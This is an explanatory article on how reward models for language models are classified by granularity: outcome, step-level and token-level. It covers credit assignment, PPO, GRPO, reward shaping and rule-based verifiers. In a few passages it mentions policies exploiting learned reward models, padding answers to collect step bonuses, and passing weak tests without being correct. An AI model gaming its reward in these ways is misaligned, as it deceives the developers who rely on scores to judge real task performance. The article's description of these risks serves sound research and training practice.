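# Outcome, step-level and token-level reward models: classifying reward models by the granularity of their signal

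## How a reward reaches the tokens of a language model's answer

A reward model scores the output of a language model. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers, or to train the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Such training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a number for each result and shifts towards the actions that received higher numbers. Reward models differ in how much text one score covers: a whole answer, one step of reasoning or a single token.

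A language model reads and writes in tokens, each usually a word or a piece of a word. An answer can contain thousands of tokens, and training adjusts the probability of each. A single score for the whole answer doesn't show which parts of it caused its success or failure. Working that out is called credit assignment, and finer-grained reward models are built largely to help with it.

### Where the number comes from

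For a task such as arithmetic, a program can check the final answer and return 1 or 0. Where no program can judge, developers usually collect comparisons: a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person choosing $y_c$ over $y_r$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

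$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%.

To fit such a model, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal representation of the answer's last token into one number. They then minimise the loss

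$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over the collected comparisons, where $y_c$ is the answer the person chose. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls towards zero as the chosen answer pulls ahead, and grows roughly in line with the gap when the model has the order badly wrong. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a score of 2.3 has no meaning on its own.

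### Generation as a series of decisions

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) sets out the usual way to describe language models in terms of the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning. The policy, written $\pi$, is the language model in training, which gives a probability to each possible next token. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, also called the prefix. The action $a_t$ is the next token. Each transition appends that token to the state, so transitions are deterministic and all the randomness comes from sampling tokens from the policy. The episode ends when the policy produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. A complete sampled answer is called a rollout, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

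In the basic setup, every token receives a reward of zero except the last, which receives the score $R$ of the whole answer. This reward is sparse because it arrives only at the end, whereas a dense reward arrives at many points within the answer. The return from a given position is the sum of all rewards from there on. Reinforcement learning in other fields often multiplies later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, but for language models $\gamma$ is almost always 1. Lambert explains that the score applies to the completed answer, so there is no reason to give early tokens less weight. With a sparse reward and no discount, the return is $R$ from every position, regardless of how much the token there affected the answer's quality.

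Treating each token as an action is a modelling choice. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on training with rule-based rewards, describes an alternative in which the whole answer is a single action and the episode lasts one step. *TDRM* (2025), a paper on reward models for reasoning, treats each newly generated sentence as an action. The policy still writes token by token in every case, and the choice affects only where a reward or an estimate of progress can be assigned.

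### Value and advantage

Three quantities describe how an answer is going. The prefix value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if the policy $\pi$ finishes the answer from prefix $s$. When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, this is the probability of eventual correctness, which is how Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use it in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the policy first writes token $a$ and then carries on as usual. The advantage is the difference:

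$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The advantage measures how much better a token is than the policy's average choice at the same point. The advantage, the state value and the action value all depend on the policy. A half-finished proof has a higher value under a strong model than under a weak one, and its value changes as the model is trained.

Appending a token is deterministic and earns no reward until the end of the answer, so $Q(s_t,a_t)$ equals $V(s_{t+1})$, and a token's advantage is the change in prefix value it causes. Suppose a policy is multiplying 17 by 24 and has written "340 +". It continues with "68", which is correct, 94% of the time, and with "78" otherwise. It reaches the right answer in 95% of cases after "68" and in 10% after "78", by correcting the error. The prefix value before the choice is therefore about 0.9, and the advantage is about +0.05 for "68" and about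 −0.8 for "78".

The sum of these changes over a whole answer is $R - V(s_0)$, the result minus what was expected from the prompt alone, because the intermediate values cancel. Exact advantages would therefore solve credit assignment by dividing this difference among the tokens that produced it, but nobody has the exact values. One can estimate $V$ at a prefix by sampling several completions from it and counting successes, but doing so at every token of a long answer takes far more compute than generating the answer.

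### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change them:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The derivation starts from the fact that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This turns the gradient of an average into an average that can be estimated from samples. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The choice of prompt and the appending of tokens do not depend on $\theta$, so they contribute nothing to the gradient. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in parameters that makes token $a_t$ more likely. The number $\Psi_t$ is the credit that token receives,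 which raises its probability if positive and lowers it if negative. One can read nearly every method of training on rewards as a choice of $\Psi_t$.

The simplest choice is $\Psi_t = R$ for all tokens. This is correct on average because helpful tokens appear more often in successful answers, and the effects of irrelevant tokens cancel out over enough rollouts. In a single rollout, though, most of the credit is noise. If the policy writes "78", then corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer, 408, the reward reinforces the mistake along with the correction.

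Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise. Any baseline will do so long as it does not depend on the token that the policy chose, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, and so

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The baseline multiplies a term that averages to zero, so it leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can greatly reduce its variance. The prefix value is a natural baseline, and using it makes the advantage the credit. Lambert describes the advantage as the choice with the lowest variance in theory, if it can be computed accurately. The cruder baselines common in practice have no such guarantee. Han and Hu point out that the mean reward is the best constant baseline only if reward is uncorrelated with the squared size of the gradient.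 In language models, the gradient grows with the length of the answer, and length is often correlated with reward.

### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind much early training on human preferences, estimates advantages with a critic. The critic is a further language model that outputs one number at each token, its prediction of the return, and it learns by regression on the returns of the policy's own rollouts. Write $\hat V$ for its prediction and $r_t$ for the reward at token $t$. The one-step error is

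$$\delta_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t),$$

and a common recipe, generalised advantage estimation, adds up this error and the later ones with shrinking weights: $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$ At $\lambda = 0$ the credit is the immediate change in the critic's prediction, which has little noise but carries over any mistake the critic makes. At $\lambda = 1$ it is $R - \hat V(s_t)$, which has the opposite weakness. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default. At that setting an error 100 tokens further on has a weight of about 0.6%, so in a long answer the credit of the early tokens rests almost entirely on the critic.

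PPO can take a single score for a whole answer and still assign each token a different amount of credit, so the granularity of the reward need not match the granularity of the credit.

The "proximal" part limits the size of each update. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the rollout was sampled. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

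With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value, and a token with negative advantage stops once its probability falls below 0.8 times its old value.

A critic takes up memory, and Lambert notes that research has not settled on a good way to train one from a language model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, does without. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

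$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of answer $i$ then gets the same credit $A_i$, with clipping as in PPO. For example, four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Software that divides by $G-1$ in the standard deviation gets about ±0.87.) All the tokens of the two correct answers become more likely, including any mistakes the policy later corrected, while all the tokens of the two wrong answers become less likely, including any correct steps before an error in the last line.

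GRPO compares each answer's reward only with those of other answers to the same prompt, so if all the answers are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. Subtracting the group mean also removes the arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores. Dividing by the standard deviation undesirably gives extra weight to prompts on which the answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. For example, one correct answer among eight gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven others −0.38 each. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, but rare correct answers on hard prompts then have less effect on the model. Standard GRPO also averages over the tokens within each answer, so a token in a 100-token answer counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token answer with the same advantage.

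When these methods run at scale, the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Trainers correct for this with weights, which they clip for stability. The baseline argument above is exact only without this clipping. Han and Hu prove that when the weights are clipped token by token, subtracting the group mean generally leaves a bias in the gradient unless the trainer also centres the gradient terms.

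Many training runs also penalise the policy for drifting away from a reference model, which is a fixed copy of the policy, usually from before reinforcement learning began. The penalty is meant to keep the policy from producing strange text that scores highly but that the reward model cannot judge reliably. Lambert reports that many developers now switch off the penalty when training for reasoning.

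### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

If a sparse reward makes credit so noisy, it is tempting to add rewards along the way. This can go wrong easily. A bonus of 0.1 for each step of reasoning pays 2 points for twenty steps, twice what a correct answer earns, and the best policy under the new reward is one that pads. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that is safe. Choose any function $V'$ of the state, which they call a potential, and add to each transition the reward

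$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = V'(s_{t+1}) - V'(s_t).$$

The best policy under the new reward is the same as under the old one, however bad a guide $V'$ may be.

The added terms telescope. Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so over an answer of $T$ tokens the total is $V'(s_T) - V'(s_0)$. Suppose $V'$ is 0.4 at the prompt, 0.7 and then 0.2 at two later points, and 0 at the end. The bonuses are +0.3, −0.5 and −0.2, which add up to −0.4. Every other answer to that prompt also receives a total of −0.4, whatever its quality or length, so the bonuses don't change which answers score higher.

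This depends on some conditions:

- $V'$ must be the same at the end of every answer, by convention zero. If a wrong answer ends at 3 and a right one at 1, the wrong one gains two points on the right one, more than the single point that correctness is worth. In the version of the theorem in the course notes *Reward Shaping*, the trainer meets this condition by taking the final potential back out of the last reward.
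- If training uses a discount $\gamma$ below 1, the bonus must be $\gamma V'(s_{t+1}) - V'(s_t)$ with the same $\gamma$.
- The same version of $V'$ has to score both sides of each join. A reward model that changes halfway through scoring an answer breaks the cancellation, whereas an update between batches does not.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the decision process, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy.

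The result guarantees that shaping is safe, but not that it helps. Shaping lowers $Q$ and $V$ at each state by the same amount, $V'(s)$, so the true advantages don't change, but it can improve the estimates of them. From any position $t$ the remaining bonuses add up to $-V'(s_t)$, so a trainer that credits each token with its full shaped return is using $R - V'(s_t)$, which is the original reward with $V'$ as a baseline. Wiewiora proved a similar result for algorithms that learn $Q$ directly in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showing that shaping with a potential has the same effect as adding that potential to the starting estimates.

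The guarantee also fails if the trainer does not add up the later terms. A method that credits each token only with its own bonus, $V'(s_{t+1}) - V'(s_t)$, treats $V'$ as the true prefix value, so errors in $V'$ enter the gradient directly. Gao and colleagues, who apply such differences to individual tokens, call theirs a local shaping signal and say that it is not an unbiased estimate of the long-run return. They also include the checked outcome of the whole answer in the update.

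## The three classes and what they classify

*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts reward models into three classes by how much text one score covers. Outcome reward models (ORMs) score a whole answer. Chen and colleagues say that ORMs learn from preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula, and object that their sparse rewards make the policy hard to optimise. Step-level process reward models (PRMs) score each step of reasoning, which gives more detailed feedback, but gathering their training data takes a lot of human effort when the labelling can't be automated. Token-level models score every token, which gives the most detailed feedback possible.

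Another reason Chen and colleagues prefer token-level scores is that PPO updates the policy token by token. A reward given once per answer or once per step therefore creates a "granularity mismatch", which they say causes instability. PPO's critic can compensate for this mismatch, but only as well as it predicts the return. The token-level model Chen and colleagues propose is the Q-function Reward Model (Q-RM).

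An invented example illustrates the classes. A $20 shirt is 25% off, and the shop adds 10% tax to the reduced price, so the right total is $16.50. A policy writes three lines:

1. 25% of 20 is 5
2. 20 − 5 = 16
3. 10% of 16 is 1.60, total 17.60

A perfect ORM would give this answer 0. A perfect step-level model that checked the arithmetic of each line would give 1, 0 and 1, since the last line is correct given a price of $16. A token-level model could mark the single token "16" as the error.

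### Two classes or three

Most surveys divide reward models into only two classes, outcome and process. Examples are *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Surveys put token-level methods in different places. Zhong and colleagues discuss some of them under process rewards. Liu and colleagues mention token-level values as one response to the difficulty of deciding where a step ends, and cover rewards computed from probability ratios separately, under the form a reward takes. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists Q-RM, a token-level model, as a process model.

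Other papers explicitly make token-level rewards a subtype of process reward. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for reproducing OpenAI's reasoning model o1, divides process rewards into step-level and token-level ones according to what counts as an action. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) does the same in its taxonomy, although its formal notation distinguishes three levels. That notation assigns each reward to a token: an outcome reward to the last token of the answer, a step-level reward to the last token of its step, and a token-level reward to any token.

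The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Chen and colleagues themselves call their third class "token-level PRMs". A better argument for a separate class is that the six token-level methods they name, including their own, learn from judgments of whole answers and need no token labels. They object to step-level models because of the cost of labelling steps. A single process class therefore groups methods with very different labelling costs. This dividing line is imperfect, because some methods also produce step scores from whole-answer labels.

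Authors also disagree about what an ORM is. Chen and colleagues describe it as learning from preferences. Zhong and colleagues apply the outcome–process distinction only to problems with a known right answer, where an ORM predicts the probability that an answer is correct, and they treat preference training separately. Liu and colleagues count both kinds of model as ORMs, along with models that predict numerical ratings. The type of model affects how its score can be used. If a well-calibrated model predicts correctness, a score of 0.7 means the answer has a 70% chance of being right, but a Bradley–Terry score of 0.7 is useful only for comparison.

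### A definition that covers all three

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, give a formal definition wide enough for every class. A process reward model is a function that cuts an answer $y$ into consecutive segments and pairs each with a number:

$$f(y) = \big((y_{0:k_1}, r_0),\ (y_{k_1:k_2}, r_1),\ \dots,\ (y_{k_n:}, r_n)\big)$$

The notation $y_{j:k}$ means the tokens from position $j$ up to, but not including, $k$. An outcome model has a single segment, $f(y) = ((y, r))$, while a token-level model makes every segment one token long. Sullivan and Koller use the definition to prove that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with outcome rewards is equivalent to training with a step-level model whenever sampled answers share their opening tokens.

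Zeng and colleagues also treat the outcome reward as a special case of the process reward, but with all intermediate rewards set to zero. For a correct three-line answer, their version gives the lines rewards of 0, 0 and 1, while Sullivan and Koller's gives a single reward of 1 to the whole answer. The two versions give the same result if the trainer credits each token with the sum of all rewards from that token on, because every token then gets 1. They differ if the trainer credits each token only with the reward for its own segment, because only the last line's tokens then get 1 in Zeng and colleagues' version, while every token does in Sullivan and Koller's.

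The definition doesn't specify where one step ends and the next begins. Sullivan and Koller note that some trainers instruct the policy to mark its own steps, while others start a new step wherever the policy was very uncertain about the next token. Trainers can also compute the scores without a trained reward model, by sampling completions and checking their results.

### What gets a label, a score and credit

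Each class is named after one unit of text, but a training system can have three different units: the one that people or programs label, the one that the reward model scores, and the one that receives credit when the policy learns.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI made part of this distinction explicit in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They compared outcome supervision with process supervision, and specified that both terms refer to what the reward model learns from, not to any signal that the policy might later receive from it. They did not train their policy with reinforcement learning. Anyone who wants to do so must first convert the step-level scores into either step rewards or advantages, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

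A reward model can score smaller units than its labels cover. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built an early verifier to check answers to GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school maths problems. They labelled each sampled answer right or wrong by its final result alone, but by default they trained the verifier to predict correctness after every token. Pan and colleagues credit this work with first proposing the ORM, and its labels fit that name, but Cobbe and colleagues say its predictions can be viewed as a token-level value function.

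The table compares this verifier with four other kinds of model. One of them, the log-ratio reward, divides a token's probability under a model trained on preferences by its probability under a fixed reference model, then takes the logarithm and scales it to get the token's score.

| Model | Unit with a label | Unit with a score | Unit that receives credit in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry preference model | Pair of whole answers | Whole answer | All tokens alike under GRPO; each token separately under PPO, through the critic |
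| GSM8K verifier (Cobbe and colleagues) | Whole answer | Each token | None: the verifier only ranks finished answers |
| Human-labelled step model (Lightman and colleagues) | Each step up to the first error | Each step | None: the model only ranks finished answers |
| Log-ratio reward | Pair of whole answers | Each token | Each token, under PPO from its own reward and later ones |
| Q-RM (Chen and colleagues) | Pair of whole answers | Each token | Each token, under PPO from its own score minus a learned baseline |

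Four of the five models learn from whole-answer labels, but three of those four score individual tokens. A fine-grained score therefore doesn't imply that the training labels were fine-grained. These three models have to infer from many whole answers which tokens mattered, and the labels don't directly correct them when they credit the wrong ones.

The unit of the signal can also change after scoring. To rank answers, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, which gave one score per answer. Chen and colleagues later trained a step-level model on the same human labels and used it in PPO, which assigns credit to individual tokens.

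Some recent methods deliberately credit a smaller unit than the one they score. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) takes an existing process model and estimates how much its score would change after replacing each token in turn with a blank one. The sizes of these estimated changes become the token rewards. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) deals with agents, which are language models that carry out a task through a series of actions. It first determines how much credit an action deserves, then how to spread that credit over the action's tokens.

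### What a score can mean

Two models that score the same unit may still measure different things. For Liu and colleagues, the key question about a step label is whether it represents the step's local correctness or its expected contribution to the final answer. The shirt problem shows how much these can differ. The numbers below are again invented, and the prefix value is the chance of reaching $16.50.

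| Text so far ends with | Local correctness | Prefix value | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | – | 0.8 | – |
| "25% of 20 is 5" | 1 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| "20 − 5 = 16" | 0 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| "10% of 16 is 1.60, total 17.60" | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |

**Local correctness** means that a step is right given what comes before it. Conventions differ on how to label the steps after an error. The table labels the last line 1 because its arithmetic is sound. Lightman and colleagues supervised their model only up to the first wrong step, so they would leave the last line unlabeled. Zeng and colleagues illustrate process rewards with a solution in which both the faulty line and the one after it count as wrong, which would make the labels 1, 0 and 0. Datasets of step correctness can therefore label the same answer differently.

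**Prefix value** measures how likely the policy is to reach a correct answer from the current point. It is 0.1 rather than 0 after the second line because the policy sometimes notices the mistake and corrects it. A correct step can leave the value unchanged or lower it. For example, "20 + 25 = 45" is true, but a policy that writes it here is probably taking the wrong approach. Pan and colleagues suggest that correctness and value may be orthogonal. They report that their DuaShepherd model, which predicts the two with separate outputs, did better than a model that predicted value alone.

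How a trainer estimates the value also affects what it means. Pan and colleagues describe two labels computed from sampled completions. The soft label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer, while the hard label is 1 if any of them does. If one in ten completions from "20 − 5 = 16" reaches the correct answer, the soft label is 0.1 but the hard label is 1, the same as for a line with no mistake.

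**Change in value** measures how much each step changed the chance of success. The three changes add up to −0.8, the result minus the starting value. Within the second line, writing "20 − 5 =" introduces no error, so the value stays near 0.9, and then "16" lowers it to 0.1. If "16" is a single token, it accounts for the entire drop. GRPO would instead penalize every token equally, including those in the correct first line.

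**A share of a total** comes from dividing one number for the whole answer among its parts. Chen and colleagues give the example of a method that redistributes an answer's reward using attention weights, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each token. Changes in value are also shares of a total, but shares need not follow the value. If a method divides the same −0.8 among the three lines with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the lines get −0.16, −0.40 and −0.24. The correct first line loses credit because the total is negative and all the weights are positive. Dividing the raw score of 0 would give every line 0, so it would not distinguish between them.

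These meanings matter when a trainer adds scores together. Used as rewards, the local labels give the wrong answer to the shirt problem a total of 2, and the prefix values after its three lines give it 1.0. If the policy splits the last line in two after "1.60", the local labels total 3, which rewards padding, while the changes in prefix value still total −0.8.

"Contribution" is ambiguous because it depends on the alternative used for comparison. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, Zhang (2026) defines it as the difference in expected reward between what the policy wrote and some alternative, starting from the same state and continuing under the same conditions. The −0.8 for "16" compares it with the policy's average choice at that point. If the prefix value after "15" would have been 0.95, then the contribution of "16" compared with "15" is −0.85.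 *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* uses a blank token as the alternative. Zhang warns against merging predictive value, plausibility, information gain and causal contribution into a single unspecified number called credit. He 
regards the outputs of critics and process models as proxies until someone has checked them against real continuations or interventions.

Some meanings of a score suit only certain units of text. In "20 − 5 = 16" it makes little sense to ask whether the minus sign is correct on its own. Zeng and colleagues observe that the meaning of language emerges from combinations of tokens, so it is often more natural to judge a whole solution. A prefix value, however, exists after every token, which helps explain why so many token-level models estimate values or changes in value rather than correctness. Chen and colleagues, for example, interpret Q-RM's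 scores as proxies for action values under the best possible policy, not the current one. Which policy the values belong to can matter a great deal. Zeng and colleagues cite an experiment in which shaping rewards with a different policy's value function did harm.

Other token-level numbers do not measure quality. Pan and colleagues give objectives that penalize drift from a reference model as an example of token-level reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) groups such penalties with length penalties and checks for forbidden words, and argues for keeping these dense signals separate from methods of credit assignment. The drift penalty gives every token in the shirt answer a number that depends only on how the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, not on whether $16 is the right price.

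### Sentences, spans, segments and turns

Much of what reward models score falls between the three named units. Chen and colleagues mention feedback on sentences and on spans (marked stretches of text of any length). They treat both as finer versions of process rewards, but consider them impractical at scale because people have to annotate the text by hand. Wu describes one such method, Fine-Grained RLHF, which gives segments of an answer separate feedback on relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. Wu discusses this method under human feedback rather than process rewards, probably because its segments are not steps in an argument.

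The length of a reasoning step depends on how the text is divided. Lightman and colleagues trained their policy to put each step on a new line, which made the boundaries easy to find but let the policy determine how long each step was. Pan and colleagues describe one method that starts a new step where the policy's next-token prediction is uncertain, and another that uses a language model to divide the text into parts with a unified purpose. Liu and colleagues mention methods that merge neighbouring steps. In the shirt answer, the last line could be one step or two, and a cut based on uncertainty could fall in the middle of a calculation. Two models described as step-level may therefore score different amounts of text at a time.

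Checklists fit the scheme least well. The rubric survey counts a checklist item as a unit alongside tokens, steps and whole responses, but an item such as "gives the total in dollars" is a criterion rather than a stretch of text, and several items can apply to the same sentence. Sullivan and Koller's definition covers this case only if one first combines the item results into a single number per segment.

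Agents require a larger unit. Zhang divides an agent's work into episodes, episodes into turns, turns into segments, and segments into tokens. A turn is one complete response by the model, after which the environment returns something, such as a program's output or a web page. Zhang reports that episodes commonly run from 10 to more than 100 turns and often exceed 100,000 tokens. One turn can be as long as a whole answer in a chat. A score for a turn is an outcome score if the turn counts as the complete task, but a step-level score if the whole episode does.

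If the trainer has only one reward for the whole episode, a wrong tool call in the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) describes credit assignment across turns as less settled than credit assignment across tokens within a single response. Some methods add a reward at each turn, while others compare actions taken from the same state in different attempts.

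Prefix values are also harder to define for agents. In a maths answer, the text so far is the state, so a trainer can restart from any point and sample new endings. An agent may have deleted a file or bought a ticket, and feeding the same text back to the model does not undo that, so the trainer must also restore the environment. Zhang proves that without this restoration, or strong assumptions in its place, the text, action and reward may not be enough to determine whether the action helped or hurt.

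## Outcome reward models: one score for a whole answer

Developers use the name "outcome reward model" for a model trained on people's preferences, for a model trained to predict whether an answer is correct and, more loosely, for a program that checks the answer by rule. All three score the answer as a whole, but the program isn't trained.

### Models trained on preferences

A preference model has a scoring layer on the last token of an answer and learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. Lambert describes a version of its loss, from Meta's Llama 2, that also takes into account how much better the chosen answer was:

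$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

With $m = 0$, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. If an annotator rated the two answers 5 and 2, $m$ could be 3. If the reward model then scores the better answer three points higher, the loss is still 0.69, the same as for a tie without the margin, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less at larger scale.

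Annotators often rank several answers at once. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on preferences, they ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Each answer appears in several pairs, and the reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled the pairs throughout the dataset. OpenAI therefore put all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses. Developers also usually train a preference model for only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

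### Models trained to predict correctness

When a problem has a known answer, each sampled answer can have its own label, with no need for pairs. For the GSM8K verifier, Cobbe and colleagues trained a language model briefly on grade-school maths and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. The verifier, a second language model, learned from these solutions to predict after every token whether the final result would be right. In the form that Lambert treats as canonical, the loss for an answer of $T$ tokens is

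$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[z\log p_t + (1-z)\log(1-p_t)\Big],$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $p_t$ is the predicted probability of correctness after token $t$. This is a cross-entropy loss. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error instead, and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

Copying one label to every token can give the same line different targets in different answers. The correct first line of the wrong shirt answer, "25% of 20 is 5", gets a target of 0 there, but a target of 1 in other sampled answers that open with it and end correctly. If a share $q$ of the answers with a given opening are correct, a prediction of $p$ at that point has an average loss of $-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = q$. Squared error has the same minimum. With enough data, the prediction therefore approaches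 the prefix value of the policy that wrote the answers, which is 0.9 after the first line of the shirt answer. In practice, most long openings occur only once in the data, so the model must generalise from similar ones.

Cobbe and colleagues compared this per-token verifier with one that made a single prediction at the end of the solution. The per-token verifier learned more slowly but ended up more accurate, while the single-prediction verifier soon began to overfit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that predicting throughout the solution encourages the model to judge the reasoning and not just memorise final answers. But with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the single-prediction verifier performed about as well. The per-token verifier's advantage may therefore have come mostly from resisting overfitting.

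At test time, the first model generated 100 solutions to each problem, and the verifier picked one. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions up to 400 and fell beyond that, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. A small verifier also worked well with a large generator, which suggested to them that verifiers often rely on coarse cues instead of thorough checks.

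Cobbe and colleagues didn't call their model an ORM. Lambert traces the name to 2022, when it meant a model that predicted the word "correct" or "incorrect" after each reasoning step. Lightman and colleagues went back to a prediction at every token. Others then widened the term to any model that predicts whether an answer is correct, and some applied it to Bradley–Terry models trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Lambert rejects this last use because such a model still learns by comparison and gives one score per answer. In Lambert's terminology, an ORM has an output at every token, while a preference model has one only at the end.

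### Verifiers and current practice

If a program can check the answer, no learned model is necessary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives examples: algebra software or a proof checker for mathematics, test suites for code, database lookups for facts, and the result of a game. The training objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathrm{verify}(y,y^*)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

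where $y^*$ is the known answer and the second term is the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The main advantage of a fixed rule is that it has no learned errors for the policy to exploit. Training against a learned model risks reward exploitation, in which the policy raises its score without getting better at the task. A rule also takes little compute and needs no human judgments beyond the known answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the availability of such rewards as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. DeepSeek's team decided against step-level models for R1, partly because of the risk of exploitation.

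Rule-based rewards can also be wrong. A program can pass a weak set of tests without being correct, which the *Hitchhiker's Guide* treats as the only way this kind of training can fail. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes another way. The environment in which code runs can crash, so that an attempt fails for reasons unrelated to the policy. The GLM-5 team excluded such attempts from training, and had an AI agent revise automatically written tasks to remove shortcuts. It is less clear how much these errors matter, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards.

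Answer checks remain standard, and *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable or rubric-graded rewards "a standard stage of post-training". In that paper, training on a single set of software tasks raised the score of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%. The model's own report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), describes a typical verifier, which compiles the policy's solution to a competitive programming problem and runs it against tests. It returns 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less, so a solution that passes nine tests out of ten gets the same reward as an empty file.

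Developers have also extended these rewards beyond maths and code. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists 21 training environments, including safety, chat and puzzles, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports using verifiable rewards to train tool use. The reward can also depend on more than correctness. On some prompts, Nemotron 3 Super's reward took the number of tokens into account, to teach the model to answer with less effort.

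For tasks that no rule can settle, practice varies:

- Nemotron 3.5 Super's developers send each answer to either a verifier or a reward model, depending on the task.
- GLM-5's combine rules, ORMs and generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgment. They found ORMs efficient and low in noise but easier to exploit, and generative models more robust but noisier.
- DeepSeek's stopped using conventional scalar reward models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The policy itself acts as the generative reward model, judges answers against rubrics, and receives training in judging as well as in answering.

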